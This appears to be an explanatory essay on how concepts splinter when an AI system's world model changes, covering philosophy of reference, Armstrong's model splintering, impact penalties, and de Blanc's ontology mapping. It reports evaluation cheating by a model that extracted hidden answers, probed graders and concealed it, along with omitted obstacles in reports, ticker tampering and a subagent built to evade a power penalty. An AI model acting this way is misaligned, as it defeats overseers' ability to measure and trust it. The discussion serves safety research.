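At 0.6c, a body's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its rest mass m, so its momentum is 1.25m × 0.6c = 0.75mc. If we measure the body's velocity with a clock that travels with it, the clock runs slow and we get 0.75c, so the same momentum is m × 0.75c. If "velocity" has this second meaning, rest mass fits both of Newton's beliefs, while relativistic mass fits neither. This is an advantage for rest mass, but it comes from changing the meaning of "velocity", which Newton did not measure with a traveling clock, so someone still has to choose which of his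 words to reinterpret.

Norton also thinks that "mass" kept its referent, for a more general reason. If every coin in a bag weighs about 5 grams and the coins together weigh 51 grams, there must be ten of them, because there can't be 10.2 coins. A slightly wrong description can likewise pick out the right thing if there are no other candidates nearby. He calls a set of possible referents *sparse* if they are well separated and *dense* if each has others very close to it. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, similarly argues that imprecise definitions do not normally make a term's referent indefinite.

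Norton links the choice between sparse and dense to a person's general attitude to science, since realists tend to see few candidates and antirealists many. But the number of candidates also depends on the concept. Electric charge has no close rivals in special relativity, whereas rest mass and relativistic mass become indistinguishable at the speeds where Newton's theory works. Assuming sparseness is therefore especially risky for "mass".

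Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, proposes a test that physicists can apply before anyone knows the next theory. They check whether they can specify a term's referent within the range where their own theory is accurate. The restriction to that range is sensible but helps little with splintering, because the rival versions of a concept agree there and the dispute is about cases outside it.

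Philip Kitcher questioned the assumption that a word must have the same referent every time. His example was "dephlogisticated air", a term from an eighteenth-century theory on which burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The chemist Joseph Priestley sometimes used the term for air from which phlogiston had gone, and then it referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. At other times he used it for the gas he had made by heating mercury oxide, which was oxygen. Kitcher called the set of events that can fix a term's referent its *reference potential*. We decide which event fixes the referent on a given occasion by attributing to the speaker beliefs and desires that relate to the world as ours do, as far as possible.

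Stathis Psillos objected that Priestley thought these were the same gas, so Kitcher's account splits a term that Priestley used with a single meaning. Ryan replies that it would be stranger if Priestley had described so much of the chemistry of oxygen without ever referring to oxygen. This reply seems right, and it means that a speaker can use a term with two referents without knowing that it has two.

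Kitcher's account works less well for "mass". Priestley's uses of his term had different origins, whereas Newton could weigh a stone at rest without doing anything that favored either quantity. The furred red cube could resemble either case. If the manager gave one order while holding up a color chart and another while feeling for fur, the occasions would settle what each order meant. But if the manager only said "count the rubes", nothing about the occasion would settle it. Kitcher wrote in 1978 that he knew of no convincing historical case that required partial reference, but he and Kyle Stanford described one in 2000.

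### Cases that no definition foresaw

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher and former member of the Vienna Circle, argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that almost every word for things in the world has *open texture*. However carefully we define such a word, something could happen that the definition does not cover. He imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, and a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. We could add a rule for each of these cases, but only because Waismann has already thought of them.

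Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Furniture" is vague because people already disagree about bookends, and a shop could end the disagreement with a more precise rule. "Gold" may have no disputed cases today and still have open texture. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, and thought no set of rules could remove it.

This strongly supports indefiniteness, but it doesn't show that every surprising case is indefinite. A car in a color nobody has seen before is still a car. Kuhn discusses an intermediate case, an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young. Zoologists now call the platypus a mammal, and Kuhn thinks that being a mammal is no longer quite what it was. But Linnaeus had named mammals after their breasts, so someone who thinks zoologists discovered the answer can say that producing milk was always the test. Both accounts fit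 the history, and nobody at the time had to choose between them to classify the animal.

### What Kuhn thought translation could not preserve

Kuhn went further and called two theories *incommensurable* if no common language can fully express both, so that some statements in the older theory have no exact translation in the newer one. He used "translation" to mean a mechanical procedure that replaces each phrase with another without changing whether any statement is true. A modern reader can still understand the older theory, but only by learning its language, much as people become bilingual.

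Kuhn's argument starts from how students learn the words "force", "mass" and "weight". A teacher can introduce mass through Newton's second law, that force is mass times acceleration, and then present the law of gravity as a finding from observation. Another teacher can introduce mass through the law of gravity and present the second law as the finding. Their students will agree about the mass of every object, just as the factory's two inspectors agreed about the 200 rubes and bleggs. Suppose the Moon's orbit then differs from Newton's predictions. Students who learned mass through the second law can consider changing the law of gravity, but to them the second law is part of what "mass" means. The reverse is true for students who learned mass through gravity. Changing both laws changes the vocabulary, and Kuhn thought the step to Einstein's theory was such a change.

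Kuhn was right that modern physics has no word with all the connections that Newton's "mass" had, because no quantity has them all. But a physicist can explain this in modern terms, and can say which of Newton's statements were true under each reading of "mass". Ryan similarly concludes that theories can be incommensurable without being untranslatable. A successor concept also doesn't have to preserve every law in which the old word appeared, so a concept could have a single successor even if Kuhn's claim is true.

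### Unstated and undefined preferences

In his 2020 post, Armstrong applied a similar distinction to people's preferences. Some are genuine, but people haven't expressed them in enough detail. Others are fundamentally undefined for the new case. Asking more questions can bring out a preference that people have but haven't stated, but if they have none, something else has to resolve the ambiguity.

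Armstrong thinks that undefined preferences are common. In the AXRP interview, he denied that human values have a true essence to be discovered. People have partial values for situations they have met or imagined, and these often conflict when extended to new ones. He still thinks some extensions succeed, such as the one from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the sentence's authors did not intend. One could call this a discovery about equality or a decision to widen it. The women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848 changed the sentence to "all men and women are created equal" rather than rely on the old wording.

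The concept of death gives an example of each kind of preference. Imagine that a doctor from 1850, who wants to prevent deaths, visits a modern hospital where a surgeon is about to stop a patient's heart and replace it. Once the doctor understands that the patient will soon be walking, she will surely want the operation to go ahead. She and her colleagues will say so however we word the question. We could also have predicted her answer from what she said in 1850 about why death is bad. This is good evidence that she already had the preference and had never needed to state it.

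In the next room, a ventilator keeps a brain-dead patient's heart beating. The doctor might say that switching off the machine would cause a death, yet refuse to keep a bed for this patient if someone who could recover needed it. Her old reasons support both responses, because she cared about keeping hearts beating and about people getting better, and had never had to separate the two. People still disagree about such patients. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death, and New Jersey law still makes an exception for people whose religion rejects brain death. It is more plausible in this case that the doctor had no preference to state.

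An observer could get either case wrong. Unstable answers may come from confusion about the facts or from a hard question, as with the older children who understood density but made mistakes when paper covered the blocks. A doctor's answers may be stable because she made up her mind when we first asked and then stuck to it. We can check for this by asking similar doctors the same questions in different orders. If the answers depend on which question came first, the interview probably helped create the preference. The doctor's feelings are a weaker guide. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that people feel torn when their values splinter, but a doctor can also feel torn between two patients when she clearly wants to save both.

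Philosophers also disagree about whether there is always a hidden answer. Timothy Williamson and others hold that even vague questions, such as whether a moderately wealthy person is rich, have answers that we can never know. Field finds this unbelievable. He thinks it confuses facts that we cannot check, such as some details of the inside of a black hole, with questions that have no answer. He borrows a clear example of a question with no answer from Robert Brandom. Suppose an isolated community invents complex numbers and writes the two square roots of −1 as / and \\. Nothing could determine which of these is our i, because i and −i have the same mathematical properties apart from their names.

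With the square roots, we know there is no answer because the candidates are perfectly symmetrical. Preferences are never that symmetrical, and an observer hears only a few of the answers a person might give, so it is easier to show that a preference was unstated than that it was undefined. A single good prediction of the doctor's answers is evidence that she had a preference. If no one finds such a prediction, how strongly that suggests she had no preference depends on how thoroughly they searched.

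## Why this matters for an AI system's goals

A historian can leave open what Newton meant by "mass", but an AI system whose goal contains an unclear concept will act on some version of it. Armstrong thinks this makes splintering dangerous. His argument, spread over several posts and an interview, has five premises:

1. People specify goals using concepts that are clear only in a limited range of cases.
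2. As a system becomes more capable, it refines its model of the world and brings about situations outside that range.
3. Some of these refinements leave a concept with several natural successors.
4. The original data or instructions do not choose among the successors.
5. Pursuing the wrong successor can do serious harm.

If all five are true, a capable system can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that fits everything its designers told it. How likely this is depends on how often concepts split, and on whether the system commits to one version or holds back when it finds several.

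### How well the premises hold up

Everyday concepts have a limited range, though it may be wide enough for most purposes. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says the concept of human rights has extended fairly easily because the division between humans and everything else is relatively clear. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the division is less clear. He adds that human rights would be more complicated if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, since they might not have valued some of the things we value. The clarity of "human" therefore depends partly on which species happened to die out, and a powerful AI system could create new beings that are neither clearly human nor clearly non-human.

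The premise about capability does not apply to every system. If workers remove odd objects from the factory's belt before the sorting robot sees them, the robot never needs a full theory of rubes. Armstrong contrasts this with an AI chief executive whose reward is the company's stock price, as shown on a ticker. While the system is weak, it can raise the number only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough to take control of the ticker, it can tamper with the number, as in the carbon dioxide example. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, has argued that abilities will at some point carry over to new situations much more easily than goals.

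The history of physics supports the premise that some concepts have several successors, but other concepts in physics, such as electric charge, have only one. Nobody knows what proportion of the concepts people use to state goals have several.

The claim that the original data do not determine which successor concept to use is strongest when the data are only labels. Armstrong imagines a system that learns from videos of happy and sad people. "Produce videos of happy people" fits this training perfectly. "Make real people happy" fits slightly less well, but much better than a theory about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He believes, but has not proved, that a system with a decent model of the world would find the version about real people fairly easily. Instructions can narrow the choice further because they often come with reasons. But more data will not help if people's preferences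 about the new case are undefined rather than just unstated.

Armstrong limits the premise about harm. He thinks a vast range of balances between liberty and the absence of pain would produce very good worlds, even though no one knows the exact balance to strike. Similarly, most people have never decided how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost none of the answers they might give would lead to a world without art or people. Choosing a slightly different successor may therefore do little damage. The danger is greatest when the successor leaves out something important and the system is powerful enough to sacrifice it.

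### Honor, the protection of women, and happiness

Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honor. The word has since meant reputation, chastity, a right to precedence, personal integrity and vengeance, among other things. An AI that took honor to mean reputation could improve everyone's by suppressing news of their misdeeds, while one that took it to mean vengeance might encourage families to kill each other over insults.

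Armstrong thinks most people in honor cultures would have felt sure that honor was a single, well-defined thing, but Homer may have been less sure. In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon dishonors Achilles by taking away his prize, a captive woman. Agamemnon later offers enormous compensation, but Achilles refuses it and says he already has honor from Zeus. A careful Greek programmer could have learned from this scene that a person can have honor without prizes.

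Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never finished building it. Armstrong's next thought experiment imagines that he did, and that he told it to protect women. In middle-class England before 1870, anyone who knew that a person wore dresses in public could infer that she could not vote, could not own property if she was married, and was expected to run the household. Many of these correlations have since weakened or disappeared.

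Weaker correlations make a category less informative, but they do not by themselves make it ambiguous. Problems arise when a rule uses the category as a stand-in for something else. In 1850, protecting a married woman included making sure somebody provided for her, because the law gave her little control over property. If the machine kept applying that rule after the law changed, it might put her money under a guardian's control. "Protect" was also less clear than it seemed. In 1842 Parliament banned women from working underground in mines, which kept them out of danger but also took away their wages.

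In Armstrong's last example, a modern programmer tells a superintelligent system to increase human happiness. Today a happy person usually has friends, good health, interesting thoughts, some freedom, a continuous sense of identity and a carbon-based body. Armstrong is confident that a happy person need not be carbon-based, and that statues of happy people and stories about them should not count. But he thinks the question of whether someone without continuous experience could be happy has no answer yet, so people will have to choose one.

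The invented scores below illustrate how a new ability can turn a harmless ambiguity into a harmful one.

| Policy | Pleasure | Friendship | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Improve medical care | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Give everyone a pleasure drug | 10 | 1 | 1 |

A system that can carry out only the first two policies will improve medical care, whichever column defines happiness. If it learns to make the drug, it will still improve medical care when happiness means friendship or freedom. But when happiness means pleasure, it will give everyone the drug, and friendship will fall from 5 to 1.

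Armstrong asks how Homer and Babbage could best have extended their own concepts. He does not want us to advise them to adopt ours, because ours will splinter too. This is a better approach, but his question is hard to answer without using modern values to decide what "best" means. For example, Homer might have preferred a version of honor that we would find appalling.

### Power and side effects

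Some proposals for making AI systems safe depend on concepts that can themselves break down. One of these is *attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues designed to discourage a system from gaining power or causing side effects. It uses a set of extra goals that the system is not trying to achieve. For each possible action, it estimates how well the system *could* achieve each extra goal afterwards, and compares this with how well it could do so after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the change:

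penalty = (1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where n is the number of extra goals and Qᵢ is the best score the system expects it could get on goal i.

Suppose a household robot could score 10 points at making tea and 6 at shelving books. If it breaks the teapot, its tea score falls to 2, so the penalty is (8 + 0)/2 = 4. If it takes over the neighbors' kitchens, its tea score rises to 30, so the penalty is (20 + 0)/2 = 10. The formula therefore discourages a kind of damage and a kind of power without defining either.

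Armstrong's objections to this approach involve *subagents*, which are systems that an agent builds to work for it. Suppose the robot builds a second robot to pursue its main task without restraint. It also tells the second robot to keep the first robot's scores at 10 and 6, obstructing the first robot if necessary. The penalty is then zero, although the two robots together may be able to take over every kitchen in the city. A robot's own options are usually a good guide to its power because nothing else is working for it, but they are a very poor guide when it has a subagent like this one.

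Armstrong and Gorman describe this as the concept of power splintering. They accept that one could equally say "power" kept its meaning and attainable utility stopped being a good measure of it. The second description seems more natural, because almost anyone would call the owner of an unlimited helper powerful. But a system that has only the formula for attainable utility cannot fall back on the ordinary concept of power.

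"Side effect" causes a different problem. In one example, a conveyor belt is carrying a plate of sushi to a diner, and another is carrying a vase to a drop where it will smash. If a robot does nothing, both objects will be gone in a minute. People want it to leave the sushi alone and rescue the vase, but a rule that counts every departure from what would have happened anyway treats taking either object off its belt the same way. Armstrong concludes that formal rules are not enough, and that a system has to learn what sushi and vases mean to people. Enough examples could teach it this, but then the system would depend on the examples for much of its ability to avoid side effects, and the formula would no longer avoid the need to specify human values.

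### Revising a model and inheriting a text

In de Blanc's original problem, an agent replaces its own model of the world. It has both models during the change, so it can in principle check what its goal used to mean. By contrast, companies that build language models often write down how a system should behave, train one system to follow the document, and later train a more capable system to follow the same document or a revised one. The new system never had the old system's model of the world. It has only the text and whatever examples the company kept.

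Suppose the document includes the rule "avoid actions that are hard to undo". The older system can only edit files in one folder, so the rule mainly applies to deleting a file that has no backup. The newer system can also post on public websites. It can remove a post a second later, but a stranger may already have copied it. "Undo" might mean restoring the system's own files and accounts, or it might mean reversing the effects on everyone else. The two readings allow the same actions for the older system but different actions for the newer one, even though neither system changed its mind about anything.

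A system that revises its own model might detect that one of its old concepts now corresponds to two new ones. A new system may apply one interpretation without detecting the ambiguity, in which case the company will discover the change only by comparing how the old and new systems handle the same cases.

Little direct evidence shows how often successive language models interpret the same principle differently. A good test would give both models the same text and unfamiliar cases, and rule out other changes in training as the cause of any disagreement. Companies' safety reports compare behavior more generally. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's report on two of its models, which performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

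This could mean that the concept of an "honest report" has split into a report in which every sentence is true and one that omits nothing important. It could equally mean that the newer models understood the standard but followed it less often. The similar scores on the other tests are also hard to interpret, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. These results are therefore compatible with the argument about inherited texts but give it little support.

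### A measurement that depends on what counts as success

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit METR, defines an AI system's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. A system with a 12-hour horizon may itself take more or less than 12 hours to complete such a task.

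In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

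| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from the rival company Anthropic. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

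METR does not describe this as splintering, but the result resembles a concept with several features that used to occur together. If a model passes a test only by doing the work, counting passed tests gives the same number of successes as counting problems solved as intended. Sol passed tests without solving the problem as intended often enough to change its apparent rank.

The resemblance is only partial, because METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, so "success" had a settled meaning. "Capability" is harder to define, because when a model cheats on a task, we don't know whether it could have solved the task honestly. Some of the uncertainty is also purely statistical. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

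Cheating was not a new problem in June, either. In January, METR (2026) had changed or removed tasks, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong, or they were easy to pass without doing the intended work. To judge Sol's ability, METR also looked at other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. A system in training gets no such check against other evidence, so if passing the tests is all that earns a reward, training favors whichever method passes them.

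### People who keep their values

Human beings seem to be a counterexample to the argument. A child who loves her dog may later learn that the dog is made of atoms, and then that atoms are nothing like tiny balls, but she keeps feeding the dog. Turner and Quintin Pope take this stability seriously in *shard theory*, their account of values. They describe a person's values as many separate influences on decisions, shaped by past rewards and activated in different contexts. If ordinary human learning produces values that survive a change of world-model, researchers should find out how.

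Armstrong replied to a defender of this view with the example of contraception. Enjoying sex and having children once seemed to belong to a single set of values, but contraception made it possible to have one without the other. Most people today regard the change as a correct extension of the old values, though some strongly disagree. Armstrong thinks a survey taken before contraception would have produced very mixed answers. He also thinks people look back on whichever values they have kept and call those their true values.

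The defender answered that the desires for sex and for children had probably come from different kinds of past reward, so they were not a single value that contraception had split. The two agreed that people handle such changes fairly well, but Armstrong doubted that the purely human method would keep working up to superintelligence. He wanted a more general procedure and compared it to addition, which works for numbers far larger than those we can recognize at a glance.

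One way to judge the dispute is to check whether people who started with similar values reach the same answer. They do in the case of the dog, but not in the case of contraception. In 1930 the Anglican bishops' Lambeth Conference accepted contraception in some circumstances and Pope Pius XI condemned it, although their churches shared a long tradition. Both churches could say that they had kept their values. The objection does show that learning about the world need not destroy a goal, which is a good reason to doubt that every large change of model is dangerous. But the argument requires only that *some* concepts have several successors, and the history of contraception supports that.

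### Concepts learned from human writing

A more recent objection is based on language models. The police AI that arrests transplant surgeons has information only about heartbeats, whereas a modern language model's training data covers transplants, brain death and the arguments over both. That data also includes many court decisions, dictionaries and works of philosophy in which people extend old concepts to new cases, so the model may have learned to extend them as people do.

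The argument is therefore considerably weaker for cases that people have already discussed. A system that learned about brain death before anyone gave it a goal does not have to discover the split later. But a system has less to learn from when a case is new to everyone, and the example of the two churches shows that "as people do" can have more than one meaning.

Evidence about how well models handle unfamiliar conceptual questions is weak. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a test in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is a different task from extending a concept, and later models may do better.

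A system can also understand a concept without pursuing it as a goal. GPT-5.6 Sol could probably have explained why extracting a hidden answer is an unfair way to solve a problem. METR reports that the model tended to conceal misbehavior as well as to cheat. This is some evidence that it sometimes represented its own conduct as something people would object to. Learning from text may give a system the right version of a concept, but training still has to make the system act on it.

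### Changes in meaning and shifts in the data

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of human values, whether a reward function or a written set of principles, will eventually fail. He argues this partly on the grounds that facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose, and that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. His argument closest to splintering is that an AI system changes the world it operates in, and so changes what value words mean there, which he calls the *extended frame problem*. He thinks this differs in kind from a shift in the data, because retraining can in principle correct a shift, whereas new data about people's preferences would still use the old concepts.

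He gives "transparency" as an example. During training, it means explaining one's reasoning clearly. Later the system learns to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, so "transparency" could now mean either clear explanation or faithful explanation. "Consent" splits in a similar way when users approve actions only because the system has cultivated their trust.

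These are good examples of concepts with two successors, but the distinctions are older than Spizzirri suggests. People have long known that a plausible excuse may not be the real reason, and English courts have long been willing to cancel gifts made under "undue influence", even without threats. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a former member of a religious sisterhood tried to recover property she had given to its superior. The judges accepted that such influence could make a gift reversible, but most rejected her claim because she had waited too long.

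The contrast with shifting data is also too sharp. If furred red cubes start arriving on the belt, that shift splits the concept of a "rube", although a shift to nine bleggs for every rube would leave it as clear as before. New labels can also use the existing vocabulary, since calling one furred cube a "rube" was enough to rule out "count the smooth objects".

Spizzirri's claim is much stronger when the people giving the labels cannot observe the feature that separates the two versions. If they see only the system's explanations and not how it reached its answers, they will keep rewarding clear explanations, and more ratings will not help unless they can also examine the system's reasoning. This limits retraining, but the limit comes from what the raters can observe and would apply even if every word kept its meaning.

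Spizzirri also considers the reply that companies can keep updating their systems. He says current methods replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the target stays fixed between updates. How much this matters depends on how quickly new cases arrive compared with the updates. He accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and worries mainly about highly capable autonomous systems. For those he wants values that develop through continuing interaction with people, though he admits nobody knows whether this is achievable. Even if it is, a system that can revise its own concepts could still choose bad replacements for them.

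### Whether the idea covers too much

Armstrong has described most problems in AI safety as variants of model splintering, and in the AXRP interview he placed the extension of concepts at the center of alignment. He regards *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it, as the result of extending the concept of a well-intentioned assistant to superhuman systems. But when he introduced the idea of model splintering, he warned that a cure for everything cures nothing, and that fitting every problem into one framework is not necessarily a good sign.

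Armstrong's formalism does not limit what counts as splintering. He says that it covers everything from a complete change in physics to the question of whether a car in a new color is still a car. In slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, he included "easy universality" in his assessment of the framework, and he told Filan that such properties are easy to get in mathematics. Filan asked whether a person's goal splinters every time the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length, since someone might want a high bank balance until a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong answered that splintering happens constantly, but that the number of useful ways to extend a concept does not keep growing. In the narrower sense of the term, the goal has not splintered, because a rule that reverses at a certain length is as contrived as "grue".

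The narrower sense is still broad, because with enough effort a theorist can describe almost any failure as the separation of two things that used to go together. A practical test is whether telling the system which version of the concept people meant would solve the problem. For Homer's AI it might, if the system did as it was told. Clarifying the concept would not help if a system already understood its designers' wishes and was hiding a different goal, or if a criminal was using the system to commit fraud.

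GPT-5.6 Sol falls in between. METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might prevent some of the cheating. But some of the methods METR counted as cheating broke rules that were already in the task. If OpenAI treated all the cheating as a problem of definition, it would rewrite the instructions without fixing whatever leads the model to ignore them.

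## Carrying a goal from an old model into a new one

Suppose an AI system tries to pursue the goal its designers gave it, but its model of the world changes and the new model lacks the terms used to state the goal. The system then has to work out what the goal requires. It could match states of the new model to states of the old one and score them accordingly. Its designers could instead state the goal in terms that every later model will keep, or look for concepts that any good model has to contain.

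### Matching the states of two models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that does not mention atoms, its goal refers to nothing in the new model.

His method applies to simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The agent's possible actions and readings stay the same when its model changes. The method has four steps:

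1. Look for a map φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old states. The map is probabilistic because a new state may fall between two old ones.
2. Look for a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not undo φ exactly.
3. Adjust both maps until each model predicts the other as well as possible.
4. Score each new state with U∘φ, the average of the old scores weighted by the probabilities from φ.

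With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, step 3 minimizes the sum

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, which is zero when they match. The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ translates a new state into old ones, predicts the effect of action x there, and translates the prediction back. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, so the matrix sizes do not fit. The version above follows his description in words.)

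De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. He expects the structures to be similar because both models describe the same reality.

### The corridor with an extra square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

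A computer search from random starting points found several maps that no small change would improve. The best map from ten runs was:

| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the new fifth square corresponds to the old right end, so the goal carries over cleanly. De Blanc tries only this goal, but the same map can be used to score others. The top row below is his result, and the other two are new calculations from his matrix.

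| Old goal | New square 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Stand on either middle square | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing on either middle square also survives almost perfectly, but the goal of standing on the third square does not. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, square 3 is two steps from the left end and square 4 is one step from the right end. The map gives square 4 a full score and square 3 about half.

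The right answer is square 3 if the designers chose the third square because they had installed a charger two steps from the left end, and square 4 if they wanted the agent to wait beside the exit on the right. Both reasons led to the same goal in the old model, but neither appears in the matrices, so comparing the matrices can't show which answer is right.

The method also does not detect the ambiguity. Under the formal definition, a reward function splinters only if some new states have no translation, but φ translates all of them, so U∘φ always exists. The score of 0.496 is not a reliable sign of doubt either, because a designer who really thought square 3 was half as good would produce the same number.

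De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end squares but not of the new middle square, which comes back as itself with probability only 0.276. It is more likely to come back as square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355).

The ambiguity is harmless in this corridor because the agent can stand still only at the ends. Its best plan under the translated goal is to step back and forth between squares 3 and 4, which puts it on each half the time. No plan could do better in the long run on either reading. An agent that could stand still on square 4 would stay there forever and never reach the charger.

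De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes such a case. An egoist who cares only about his own pleasure comes to accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so his model no longer contains a single "future self". According to the post, a reasonable egoist would start valuing the experiences of people who are partly him. A utilitarian who values everyone's pleasure would change much less, so their values could end up closer together.

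If a person is 30% the egoist, De Blanc's formula would give that person 30% of the old weight. But the egoist could care fully about anyone who is more than half him and not at all about anyone else. Everyone in his old model was either entirely him or not him at all, so both rules fit all his earlier choices.

### Goals about sensor readings

Holtman proposes defining the reward only over sensor readings and motor commands, so that the goal would not need to be translated between models. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way, since it tries to maximize the numbers that arrive on a reward channel.

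Holtman defends this approach on practical grounds. A reading comes from a physical part of the machine, so engineers can test whether the model predicts it correctly. No instrument can measure whether the model's concept of "human" still refers to the right thing. He also points out that many machine-learning designs already restrict the reward in this way.

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* considers an agent whose world model includes its own computer, perhaps because it read the design documents on the internet. When the agent considers an action, the model might predict the motors' movement from the simulated computer instead of from that action. Every action would then appear to have the same result. Holtman expects that the preference for compact rules, which also excludes the giant table of past observations, will prevent this error in most cases.

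De Blanc rejects goals about sensor readings because, as with the paperclip counter, a signal is only a proxy for the change people want. He would rather define the goal as the change itself. This objection seems decisive for an agent powerful enough to control its own sensors. For weaker agents, its force depends on how well people can protect the sensors.

The corridor shows another problem with goals about sensor readings. The two middle squares look the same to the agent, so a goal about the third square would have to describe a sequence of readings and moves. The designers might write "two moves right after seeing the left end" or "one move left after seeing the right end". Both instructions lead to the same square in the old corridor, but in the new one they lead to different squares, even though each is still clear. A goal about sensor readings keeps its meaning because the designers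 chose one version in advance, possibly without realizing they had a choice.

A compromise is to keep the goal about the thing itself, but use readings to learn what the word for it refers to. The system repeats this learning whenever its model changes. A commenter on Arbital, a website that published explanations of AI safety problems, suggested that a system could relearn "programmer" this way after adopting new physics. However, the old readings may still fit several things in the new model.

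### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* tries to remove every source of vagueness from the goal. The task is to design an agent with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

AIXI cannot easily take on this goal. It considers every computer program that could be producing its sensor readings, and gives most weight to short programs that fit the evidence. The programmers know that a program's output predicts the signal from a webcam, but they have no general rule for finding carbon atoms in the internal workings of an arbitrary program. If they ask for pictures of diamonds instead, the agent can satisfy that request by taking control of the webcam.

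Arbital therefore describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of atoms as physicists understood them around 1900. Each simulated atom has a number for its type and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent can then count diamond directly by looking for type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

The real universe does not consist of indivisible atoms, and experiments will eventually show this. AIXI-atomic cannot consider a universe of protons and quantum fields, so it looks for the simplest universe of basic atoms that would produce the same readings. That universe contains a gigantic computer, built from basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside this computer. It no longer values ordinary diamonds, because it treats them as only part of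 the simulation.

People would redefine carbon as an atom with six protons in its nucleus and carry on. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and says nobody has proposed a formula for it. De Blanc's map is arguably a formula for very small models, but it could not handle a model of every atom in the universe.

Even this redefinition leaves choices open. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same chemical bonds, so it can form diamond, but it is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether an agent should accept it may depend on how long the diamond has to last, and the original goal did not mention neutrons or duration. Arbital compares this with the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees. Once we describe a person as a collection of mental abilities, we have to decide how much to care about animals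 that have only some of them.

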